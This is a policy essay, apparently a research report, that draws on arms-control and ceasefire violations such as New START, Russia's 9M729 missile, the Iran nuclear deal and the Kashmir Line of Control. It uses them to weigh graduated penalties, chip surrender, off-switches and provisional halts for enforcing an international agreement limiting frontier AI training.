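The United States responded in stages. In March it withheld its half-yearly data because Russia had refused to provide its own. On 1 June it stopped notifying Russia about the status and location of U.S. missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It also stopped sharing technical data from missile tests. The State Department called these steps lawful countermeasures, told Russia about them beforehand and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. The United States still announced missile launches, which reduced the risk that Russia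 would mistake a test for an attack.

The countermeasures failed in their main purpose because Russia never let the inspectors back in. The two countries complied better with the warhead limits. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The United States published a total of 1,419 for March 2023, although it was no longer sending Russia the detailed data.

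After that, nobody could properly check the Russian figure. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might at times have slightly exceeded it. Independent estimates of about 1,700 warheads for each country are not evidence of cheating, because they include the weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. No public evidence shows that either country went far beyond the limit of 1,550 before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

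Matching Russia's suspension kept the United States from sharing information without receiving any in return, and it did not provoke Russia to abandon the limits. But the limits probably survived mainly because neither country was in a hurry to deploy more warheads. A laboratory close to a breakthrough would be in much more of a hurry. Withholding data would also be riskier under an AI agreement, because it would leave both sides with more unexplained alarms.

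### Management or enforcement

These cases bear on the dispute between Chayes and Chayes, who traced most breaches to ambiguity, incapacity or changed circumstances, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who thought demanding agreements needed enforcement. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes described a sequence for responding to violations: reporting, questions, technical help and increasingly public criticism. They also argued that few treaties authorise sanctions, that governments seldom use them, and that they often fail.

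The heavy-water case fits this view well. Iran could not sell its surplus fast enough, and an American purchase did more to solve that problem than a fine would have. But Downs and his colleagues could reply that the case was easy to resolve, since Iran gained almost nothing from the extra tenth of a tonne. Krasnoyarsk fits their view better, because the Soviet Union understood the rule, could afford to follow it and broke it to save money.

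The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has combined aid with trade restrictions. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the main chemicals. The other parties offered international funding to close its factories, on condition that it reported its progress and restricted its exports. Russia objected to the trade restrictions but accepted the money, and stopped production at the end of 2000. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly pay a poor country to install monitoring equipment and withhold new chips until it did.

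The best evidence for graduated penalties comes from rural communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements usually began with small penalties and increased them for repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught somebody cutting grass out of season demanded a little money or sake. A persistent offender could eventually lose access to the common land.

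Irrigation communities in Spain also charged low fines, often much less than stolen water was worth to a farmer in a drought. If fines worked only by deterrence, theft would have been widespread. Ostrom argued that people obey shared rules as long as they believe most others do too. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that the guards are watching. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year may cause lasting resentment. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that they largely supported her principles.

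Governments are in a different position from Ostrom's farmers, who knew one another, often took turns as guards and could punish a thief the next season. Her evidence is still a good reason to treat a university's unregistered cluster gently the first time. It is less useful for a secret training run, because the violator could gain enough power to ignore later penalties, which a farmer cannot do by stealing water for a night.

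### Extra monitoring, shutdowns and the surrender of chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring or new restrictions, demanding hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending the use of force. The draft does not match these responses to particular violations. Agreeing beforehand on which violations lead to which responses would make it harder to accuse the Council of favouritism. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and wants agreed warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified work before anyone builds a dangerous system.

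Extra monitoring is usually the best first penalty because it is easy to reverse and produces the evidence governments need before imposing a harsher one. The accused government will worry that its rival raised an alarm to get a closer look at a laboratory. Inspectors could reduce this worry by adding sealed power meters before they ask to see more code, and by ending the extra checks after, say, six months without another problem.

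A temporary shutdown would be suitable for a cluster that exceeded its limit, and the length of the shutdown could depend on the size of the breach. A thousand H100s at half speed perform about 4.3 × 10^22 operations a day, so the four-percent overrun is a little less than one day's work above the Strict Threshold. A shutdown of two or three days would be proportionate if the laboratory reported the overrun itself and deleted the extra training. A month might be fair if it had altered its logs.

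*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concludes that shutting down a monitored facility is a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. This is true as a matter of engineering, but the paper deliberately leaves out legal and political obstacles. A government that had decided to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. A shutdown also does not affect chips that inspectors have not found, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become the hardest problem as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

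Surrendering chips would have a more lasting effect. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, a thousand would cost about $31 million, and their owner would also lose the ability to repeat the violation. It would be better for the technical body to store the chips under seal in a third country and return them if the finding turned out to be wrong. They should not go to the accusing government, because it would then profit from accusing others.

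### Market access and joint off-switches

Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access as one of several graduated consequences. In principle, this is a good countermeasure because it hurts the violator without adding any dangerous training. But it works only if the violator has access to lose, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Washington would have to relax those controls as part of the agreement before it could threaten to restore them. Baker and colleagues similarly mention that a violator could lose its share of the benefits of AI. This could be a severe penalty for a smaller country that relied on foreign models and data centres.

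International sanctions would be much harder to use against the main parties. The proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a model, and violations of that treaty can reach the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto sanctions there, as they can in the reference agreement's own Council.

The same proposal includes penalties that act directly on the chips. Authorities could revoke the licence that a chip needs to operate, or chips could switch themselves off after a set number of operations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes another design, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include some form of kill switch.

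Scher and colleagues left such switches out of their draft because they wanted to keep to minimal methods of deterrence, but they discuss them as an option for parties worried about withdrawals. Their examples include a mutual switch with which the United States or China could permanently disable the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Parties could also put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement.

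An off-switch would stop an uncooperative violator without any bombing, but it would also be a powerful weapon. Hospitals, banks and armies increasingly depend on AI, so a government could threaten to switch off its rival's data centres during a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. Hackers might also find a way to use the switch. A permanent shutdown would fail the legal test of reversibility whenever a temporary one would have been enough.

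Frequent false alarms would also make an automatic switch expensive. Suppose each of the 830 facilities in the earlier example has 10,000 H100s, which rent for $2.50 an hour, and every alarm stops one facility for three days. Each stop would cost $1.8 million, so the roughly 100 false alarms a year would waste about $180 million. If a stop required alarms from two of three independent monitoring layers, there would be about three false stops a year, costing $5.4 million. A workable switch would therefore need more than one kind of evidence. It could also stop only training, so that customers could keep using existing models, and it could restart the chips after a few days unless a panel extended the halt.

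### Withdrawal and Protective Actions

Leaving a treaty is often an injured government's last peaceful threat. The reference agreement makes this threat almost unusable, because a party must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues want to stop a country from leaving in order to race towards superintelligence, but the same rule applies to a country that leaves because its rival cheated. That country would have to give up its hardware while facing the rival that broke the agreement. In practice, it would probably declare a material breach and ignore the exit rules.

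The draft's harshest step is the "Protective Action", which can mean sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing its chips or destroying a data centre. Except in an emergency, a government must first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues note that most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. They prefer to state it because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can also limit what governments do.

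Permission to use force invites abuse. A government could destroy a rival's most profitable data centre and call it protection. The draft offers several safeguards against this:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- It cannot serve to take territory, change a government or seize resources.
- The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
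- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended.
- The Executive Council reviews every action and can penalise an unjustified one.

These safeguards would help expose a crude pretext, but they are weakest against the countries most able to attack. The Council reviews a strike after it has happened, and either founding member could block a ruling against itself. Under the draft, other parties should also not treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation, but it seems unlikely that either founding member would agree that a strike on its own soil was proper.

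The trigger is also too broad. The draft allows Protective Actions against activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence, and elsewhere treats any unauthorised training above the limits as having that aim. Together, these rules could allow a military strike over the four-percent overrun, with only the words "necessary and proportionate" to prevent it. An explicit exemption for breaches at declared sites that inspectors can still enter would fix this.

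The legal basis is doubtful as well. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a danger that may be years away. The law of countermeasures does not permit force. States that signed the agreement might have consented to some actions in advance, though lawyers would dispute that too, and the argument would not apply to states that never signed.

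Scher and colleagues cite attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents, but concede that a precedent shows only that an action is possible, not that it will work. The record is mixed. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons effort and pursued it in secret. American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998 over its obstruction of inspectors, who had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Strikes over violations of an AI agreement could likewise end inspections when they are most needed.

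Governments might threaten sabotage even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predict a standoff in which each major power holds back because its rivals could cripple its AI projects. They deny advocating attacks and compare their work to the analysis of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describe how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres and chip factories. They argue that such a standoff can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it.

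The main worry is a government that cannot stop a threatening project with cyberattacks or sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such a government may see few alternatives to military escalation, possibly including nuclear weapons. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and does not try to settle which danger is greater.

If an agreement provides for inspectors, they can ask the operator of a declared site to cut the power and then watch to make sure it stays off, which is safer than a Protective Action. Negotiators could therefore restrict Protective Actions to hidden facilities and sites from which a government has expelled the inspectors.

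## How small violations have brought agreements down

Bombing a data centre would probably end an AI agreement outright, but much smaller acts have also brought agreements down. An agreement unravels when successive violations, retaliation or withdrawals end it, even if no single one would have. This can happen in four ways, and the four-percent overrun in the invented AI cases could start any of them.

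- Retaliation feeds on itself. The other government permits an overrun of its own, the first answers with another, and neither returns to the limit.
- Unanswered breaches accumulate. Nobody objects, so laboratories come to treat four percent over as the real limit, and later eight.
- A government that already wants to leave uses the overrun as a pretext.
- The only available penalty is so drastic that imposing it ends the agreement.

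Patience can stop a spiral of retaliation, but it also lets breaches accumulate. If a government only wants an excuse to leave, neither patience nor firmness will do much. It therefore matters whether a violation caused a collapse or only revealed that a government had lost interest in the agreement. To tell the difference, it helps to know whether the government turned against the agreement before the violation, and whether it accepted a reasonable correction when one was available.

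### The Line of Control in Kashmir

In November 2003 India and Pakistan agreed to stop firing across the Line of Control, which separates the parts of Kashmir they hold. They never signed a formal text, and the UN observers in the area do not publish their reports, so the only regular totals are each government's counts of the other's violations.

| Year | Violations by Pakistan (Indian count) | Violations by India (Pakistani count) |
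|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2,841 | 11 |
| 2004 | 4 | 6 |
| 2005 | 6 | 9 |
| 2006 | 3 | 9 |
| 2007 | 21 | 18 |
| 2008 | 86 | 30 |
| 2009 | 35 | 46 |
| 2010 | 70 | 113 |
| 2011 | 62 | 104 |
| 2012 | 114 | 252 |
| 2013 | 347 | 464 |
| 2014 | 583 | 315 |
| 2015 | 405 | 248 |
| 2016 | 449 | 382 |
| 2017 | 971 | at least 1,140 |
| 2018 | 2,936 | – |
| 2019 | 3,479 | – |
| 2020 | about 5,100 | over 3,000 |
| 2021 (first half) | 664 | – |

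The figures up to 2016 come from Jacob's *Ceasefire Violations in Jammu and Kashmir* (2017). The later Indian figures come from Deccan Herald's *J&K 2020 records highest ceasefire violations by Pakistan in 17 years*, The Kashmir Walla's *2020 records highest number of ceasefire violations between India, Pakistan*, The Tribune and Deccan Herald's *Ceasefire violations by Pakistan along J&K border declined sharply in 2021*. The later Pakistani figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir* (2018) and Arab News' *Ceasefire violations*.

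A violation here is a much larger unit than in Ukraine, where monitors counted every burst of gunfire. All the firing in one area during the 24 hours after the first shot usually counts as one violation, even if it runs to tens of thousands of shots, as Jacob explained in FactChecker's *Ceasefire violations have increased 14 times in the current NDA rule*. The totals are also disputed. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, thought Pakistan's figures were seriously inflated, but argued that the two sides' true totals must be fairly similar because retaliation is routine. All the counts show almost no firing for several years, a rise after 2011 and a surge after 2016.

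Jacob attributes much of this to local military habits. He interviewed officers from both armies and concluded that senior commanders and politicians generally did not plan or approve the violations. The most important cause was the building of bunkers and other defences near the line. An old agreement forbids such building within 500 yards. Soldiers also fired to test newly arrived units on the other side. His later book chapter, *Military Gamesmanship and Moral Ascendency*, draws on interviews with over 80 officials and ranks the causes by importance, from operational reasons through political strategy, revenge and cultural factors to accidental firing.

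Some firing was accidental, and restraint could keep it from escalating. A soldier who shoots at something on his own side of the line at night is supposed to fire a red flare to signal to the other army that it is not under attack. One night in May 2016, a burst of fire came from the Pakistani side without a flare. According to an Indian officer whom Jacob interviewed, the Indian troops judged it an accident and held their fire.

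When soldiers do shoot back, the strength of the reply determines how long the exchange lasts. Riaz Khokhar, a former Pakistani foreign secretary, told the Carnegie Endowment that Pakistan answered one shot with one and two with two, but ten with perhaps five. If every reply is a fraction r of the fire before it, an exchange that begins with ten shots will produce

10 / (1 − r) shots in total.

If each side replies at half the strength of the other's last attack, the exchange totals 20 shots. At nine-tenths strength it totals 100, and if each side fully matches the other, the exchange has no natural end.

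But the governments could stop the shooting when they wanted to. India counted 5,767 violations in 2002 and four in 2004, after Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, curbed the infiltration of militants into Indian Kashmir. Mortar fire, which grew more common in the years before 2018, normally needs approval from above the local post. Relying on interviews in Pakistan, the Carnegie Endowment concluded that violations reflect relations between the two governments as well as local conditions. Jacob largely agrees. He found that the truce tends to hold during serious talks, though he also cites a 2015 study that found no statistically significant relationship between violations and diplomatic progress.

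The Indian and Pakistani armies renewed their 2003 truce twice, with very different results. In May 2018 the generals in charge of military operations agreed by hotline to observe it fully, but India still counted 2,936 violations that year, about half of them after July. On 25 February 2021 the same two offices made a similar promise, and the firing almost stopped. India recorded only three more violations up to mid-2023, according to The Defence Space's *Fatal casualties of Indian soldiers during the last 3 years* (2023). The firing killed 24 Indian soldiers and 22 civilians in 2020, and nobody in 2022.

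By 2021, India and Pakistan both had better reasons to want a quiet border than in 2018. Indian troops were facing Chinese troops in the Himalayas after a deadly clash the year before, and Pakistan's government was short of money. These changes, unlike the wording of the promise, could explain the difference.

That quiet did not prevent a war. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, near the town of Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and within days soldiers were shooting across the line again. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. Four days of shelling, air strikes and drone attacks followed before the two armies agreed by hotline to stop. Each accused the other of breaking the new truce within hours, but it took hold.

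The violations therefore seem to have resulted from bad relations more than they caused them, though local retaliation surely made bad years worse. At their peak, there were about 14 violations a day, and Indian officials were calling the truce "redundant". The truce still recovered within days once both governments wanted it to. The 2025 war started with a massacre of tourists, after four unusually calm years on the Line of Control.

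### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and in 2008 Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the programme. The treaty allowed a country to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well beyond 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at ranges below 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could pass as legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that the treaty banned.

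The United States raised the missile privately with Moscow in 2013. When this achieved nothing, it publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. It withheld the missile's name and the evidence to protect its sources. Russian officials said they could not answer such a vague charge. American officials replied that they had privately given Moscow more than enough detail to identify the missile. Russia made its own accusations, the most serious being that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, but settled none of the disputes.

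By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. That November an American official publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal. In December the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies involved in the programme and began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty permitted as long as the United States did not test it. These were the first penalties aimed at the Russian missile, and they came more than four years after the first complaint.

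President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. In December his government declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. Russia responded in January 2019 by showing foreign military officers and journalists a launcher and the missile's container, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

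Both governments had doubts about the INF Treaty long before this. In 2007 President Putin complained that it bound Russia while other countries near its borders were building the same kinds of missile. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had called for withdrawal in 2011. American commanders also wanted ground-launched missiles in Asia to counter China's, which no treaty limited. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

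Arms-control experts had suggested that Russia let American specialists examine the 9M729 missile while the United States let Russian specialists examine the launchers in Romania. Neither side took up the idea. Governments that valued the treaty would probably have tried this before abandoning it.

The violation showed that Russia no longer wanted to be bound by the treaty, and it gave the Trump administration a good reason to withdraw, which some of its members already favoured. But it was more than a pretext, since NATO's European members supported the withdrawal because they believed the accusation. Without the missile, they would have had strong reason to oppose it.

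The slow response probably did harm too. Russia faced almost no consequences for the violation between 2013 and 2017, while the 9M729 went from testing to service with the army. A government can give up a few test missiles more easily than several finished battalions. After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but it abandoned that promise in August 2025.

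### The Iran nuclear deal after 2018

In October 2017, Trump gave a speech explaining why he would no longer certify the nuclear deal to Congress. He accused Iran of "multiple violations" and gave as his example the two times it had exceeded the deal's heavy-water limit in 2016, which Iran had corrected within weeks. He had campaigned against the deal long before these excesses could have influenced him, and his larger complaints were that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. On 8 May 2018 he withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits.

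Iran stayed within those limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to keep trade going. On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in stages, about 60 days apart, until it got relief from the sanctions, and it then did so in five steps.

- At the start of July 2019 its stock of low-enriched uranium passed the limit of 300 kilograms.
- A week later it began enriching uranium to about 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent.
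- In September it stopped observing the limits on research into advanced centrifuges.
- In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal prohibited it.
- In January 2020 it said that it would no longer accept any limit on the number of its centrifuges.

Iran considered itself the injured party and responded gradually. It announced the steps in advance, let inspectors confirm them and promised to reverse them if the sanctions ended. It also had a legal argument, because the deal said Iran could treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

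These steps brought Iran no economic relief. Washington added more sanctions, and European companies avoided trading with Iran for fear of losing American business. After assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered larger breaches. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and restricted inspections in February. In April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, it began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Talks to revive the deal stalled in 2022.

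By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Its breakout time had fallen from about a year under the deal to a week or two. Breakout time is how long a party that stops complying needs to reach the capability an agreement is meant to prevent, which in Iran's case was producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Some of the breaches could also no longer be undone, because even if Iran had shipped the uranium abroad, its engineers would still have known how to run advanced centrifuges.

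The deal's remaining members had one powerful response, a procedure known as snapback. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, any of them could notify the Council that Iran was failing to meet its commitments. Six earlier sanctions resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The negotiators designed snapback so that Russia and China could not protect Iran. It kept a veto from blocking enforcement in much the same way as the World Trade Organization's rule for adopting rulings.

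The snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could only restore all the lifted UN sanctions together. Nobody could use it to restore just the arms embargo, or to restore sanctions for six months as a warning. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but held back from snapback for more than five years, because it would have ended the deal and perhaps the remaining inspections too. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but most of the Security Council replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. While the three European countries held back, Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 4.5 percent to 60 percent.

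The three European governments finally had to decide because the right to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. They offered to extend it for up to six months if Iran restored full access for inspectors, accounted for its 60-percent uranium and resumed talks with Washington. With this offer, they were trying to create the missing intermediate step. They judged Iran's answer inadequate and triggered snapback on 28 August. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay it by six months won only four of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

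By then little was left to destroy, because Iran had stopped cooperating with the inspectors after the June bombing. The three countries were at war again by March 2026. They reached a truce in April, but within five weeks Trump said it was on "massive life support" (Wise, 2026, *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive*).

Minor violations played almost no part in this collapse, although they were mentioned in speeches. Iran kept to the main limits for as long as it received the benefits, and for a year afterwards, so the American withdrawal is by far the best explanation. Iran's later breaches were serious, but they were a response to the withdrawal. Because of how snapback was designed, the Europeans had no response available for several years between a written protest and ending the deal.

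### Whether early violations predict failure

Three cases cannot show how often small violations destroy agreements, but ceasefires in civil wars provide larger samples. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) describes the main dataset, which covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Only about a third of them failed, according to The Economist's *Shooting for peace* (2026). About half either ended without a return to war or were still in force when the study closed.

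Almost all ceasefires are violated, according to *Ceasefire Violations* (Sticher, 2022). The Economist examined nine ceasefires in and around the Middle East since 2020 and found that none stopped the violence completely, though fatal incidents fell by 81 percent on average in the first month.

If nearly every ceasefire has violations, knowing that one has occurred does little to help predict what will happen next. Suppose that 95 percent of ceasefires have at least one violation and a third of all ceasefires fail. Even if every failure came after a violation, only 35 percent of the ceasefires with violations would fail. Any useful warning would have to come from the number of violations, their seriousness, or whether they are getting worse.

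Researchers also have to decide what counts as failure, and many use deaths in battle. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher 2021) reports a study of 190 civil-war ceasefires by Sticher and Govinda Clayton. If a single death is taken to end a ceasefire, almost 70 percent of the simplest kind, which only stop the fighting, end within three months, as do about 30 percent of those that form part of a final settlement. With a threshold of 25 or 100 deaths, ceasefires last much longer.

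Counting a truce as failed after one death can be misleading, as Colombia shows. Between July 2015 and November 2016, fighting between the government and the FARC rebels killed five people in four incidents. Under the one-death rule, their truce failed in July 2015, but the two sides went on to sign a peace agreement, and the rebels disarmed.

Even with a higher threshold, the ceasefires counted as ended include those that the parties replaced with a new one, often a better one. In the main version of the study, 147 of the 190 ceasefires ended, but only 73 ended in violence.

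It is also unclear whether past failures make a new agreement more likely to fail. Jason Quinn and Madhav Joshi of the University of Notre Dame studied 196 conflicts from 1975 to 2011 and found that about 80 percent of ceasefire agreements failed. But the best predictor of an agreement's success was the number of failed agreements before it, they told GBH's *Why Broken Ceasefires Are Actually Good for Peace* (2016). They think negotiators learn to fix the weak points of the previous text. Sticher and Clayton found little effect of earlier ceasefires, but their one clear result was that the risk of a ceasefire ending at any given time was about 64 percent higher if it followed an agreement of the simplest kind.

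The hardest problem is selection. Parties that dislike a ceasefire will probably both violate it more and abandon it more, so violations can predict collapse without causing it. Suppose violations have no effect on collapse, and half of all ceasefires are between parties that want peace. In that half, 20 percent have many early violations and 10 percent collapse. In the other half, 80 percent have many early violations and 70 percent collapse. Ceasefires with many early violations will still collapse 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the rest.

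Something similar seems to distort the evidence on monitoring. In Sticher and Clayton's data, monitoring was associated with a 56 percent lower risk of termination for ceasefires that were not part of a final settlement, but an 80 percent higher risk for those that were. Monitoring itself is unlikely to cause the higher risk. Sticher suspects that negotiators include it when they already expect trouble. *Muddying the Waters* argues that changes in the balance of power can also cause failure, and that ceasefires break down faster when wider opposition to the government grows more complicated.

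Several studies suggest that deliberate decisions end more ceasefires than accidents do. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Illusion of Ceasefires* reports Patrick Burke's finding that an offensive followed 84 percent of 105 failed ceasefires in 25 wars, within 13 days on average. Armies rarely improvise an offensive in two weeks, so they had probably been preparing many of these during the truce. Burke's figure covers only failures, however, and cannot show how many successful ceasefires went through similar violations. In Syria, 32 of 44 ceasefires failed, and The Strategy Bridge's *Ceasefires in Syria* identifies three ways they led to new offensives. One side used the truce for leverage, one side used it to buy time, or cooperation broke down, and only the last of these resembles a spiral of retaliation.

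Wiehler (2021), in *Deciding on the Tit for the Tat*, studied two ceasefires on the Philippine island of Mindanao and argues that proportionate retaliation for a violation can bring both sides back into compliance. The retaliation has to protect the injured side's position in the conflict without making the agreement worthless to the other side.

In a sample of 50 civil-war ceasefires from 1989 to 2008, Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, found more violations where the text left more room for later adjustment. This does not support the view that flexible agreements are better at surviving small breaches. Park explains that the usual case for flexibility assumes the parties will deal with each other many times, while a rebel group that has handed in its weapons may not survive a single betrayal. The selection problem may also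 affect this result, since vague texts may come from parties that could not agree on much.

None of these studies directly tests whether a ceasefire with many violations in its first weeks is more likely to collapse than a similar one with few. Such a test would need weekly violation counts from neutral monitors, but according to *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (Ruohomäki, 2025), three-quarters of the ceasefires in the main dataset dealt only with stopping hostilities and had no monitoring.

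### The case against tolerance

Some strategists think that governments lose more by ignoring violations than by overreacting to them. The American strategist Fred Iklé's classic 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, argues that detection deters violators only if they expect a response, and that democratic governments have strong political reasons to explain the evidence away. That matters because some violations are deliberate tests, as Ruohomäki also notes.

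The Minsk ceasefires in Ukraine are a recent example. Charap and colleagues think the lack of any penalty for violations undermined the ceasefires. When the parties missed their deadlines, they kept up the formalities instead of revising the text. But the agreements also left Russia's reasons for intervening unresolved, so Moscow had little incentive to comply. For a future ceasefire, Charap and colleagues propose that repeated violations should automatically reopen negotiations on the terms that are failing, which would give the parties an option besides protesting or walking out.

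Germany after the First World War is the strongest example. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force. During the 1920s the German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors reported that Germany had not fully disarmed, but their governments wanted better relations with Germany and withdrew them in early 1927. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's, well beyond the Versailles limits. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France that the treaty had demilitarised, and France did nothing to stop him, although its army was much stronger at the time.

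Each of Hitler's violations of the Treaty of Versailles made the next one safer for him and a response harder for everyone else. A private commission or a patient exchange of letters would not have helped, because he intended to destroy the treaty. Pressure in 1935 or 1936 might have stopped him with far less harm than the war that began in 1939.

However, the same treaty shows that a harsh response to a small breach can backfire. In January 1923, France and Belgium sent troops to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, after Germany fell behind on the timber and coal it owed as reparations. German workers went on strike, the government printed money to pay them, and the currency collapsed. Britain disapproved, the French franc fell sharply, and the last troops left in 1925 after France accepted easier terms for Germany. This experience was one reason French governments were reluctant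 to act alone when Hitler committed much more serious violations.

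## Whether the precedents hold for AI

Most governments in the earlier cases had time to argue. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, and Iran took weeks to ship its surplus heavy water abroad. The violators could also undo the violation by demolishing the radar or exporting the water. A forbidden training run may last only a few days, and it produces a file that people can copy, so deleting the original may not undo the violation. These differences matter very little for some AI incidents, but they make the historical pace far too slow for others.

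### How long a forbidden run takes

The time depends mainly on the number of chips. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of its top speed and a little slower than in the earlier examples.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (forbidden above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
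| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times because they assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. By their figures, 16 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in two years and 10,000 chips in 1.2 days.

Under the reference agreement, an accused government has five days to explain itself. About 5,800 H100s could complete an entire forbidden run in that time. Smaller clusters can be just as urgent if inspectors object late in a run. If the run has already used 9 × 10^23 operations by then, 1,000 chips need only three more days to reach the limit.

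Many incidents are not urgent. A university technician who links 20 chips is years away from a forbidden run, so inspectors can write a letter, visit the building and wait for a ruling. The experience of the American and Soviet commission applies almost unchanged to a case like that.

The fastest clusters are also the hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. If a large cluster did stay hidden, nobody would be on site to stop a three-day run. A useful warning would have to come before the run, while the owner was still collecting chips and connecting the power.

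### Stopping first and ruling later

The parties could agree in advance on provisional halts for urgent cases at declared sites. A provisional halt would stop a training run for a few days without any finding of a violation. The operator would save the model in its current state, disconnect the cluster from outside networks and preserve the logs.

A mistaken halt would be fairly cheap. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, leaving 1,000 H100s idle for three days would cost $180,000. Developers regularly save their progress, so the laboratory could resume from its last save, and the parties could compensate it from a common fund.

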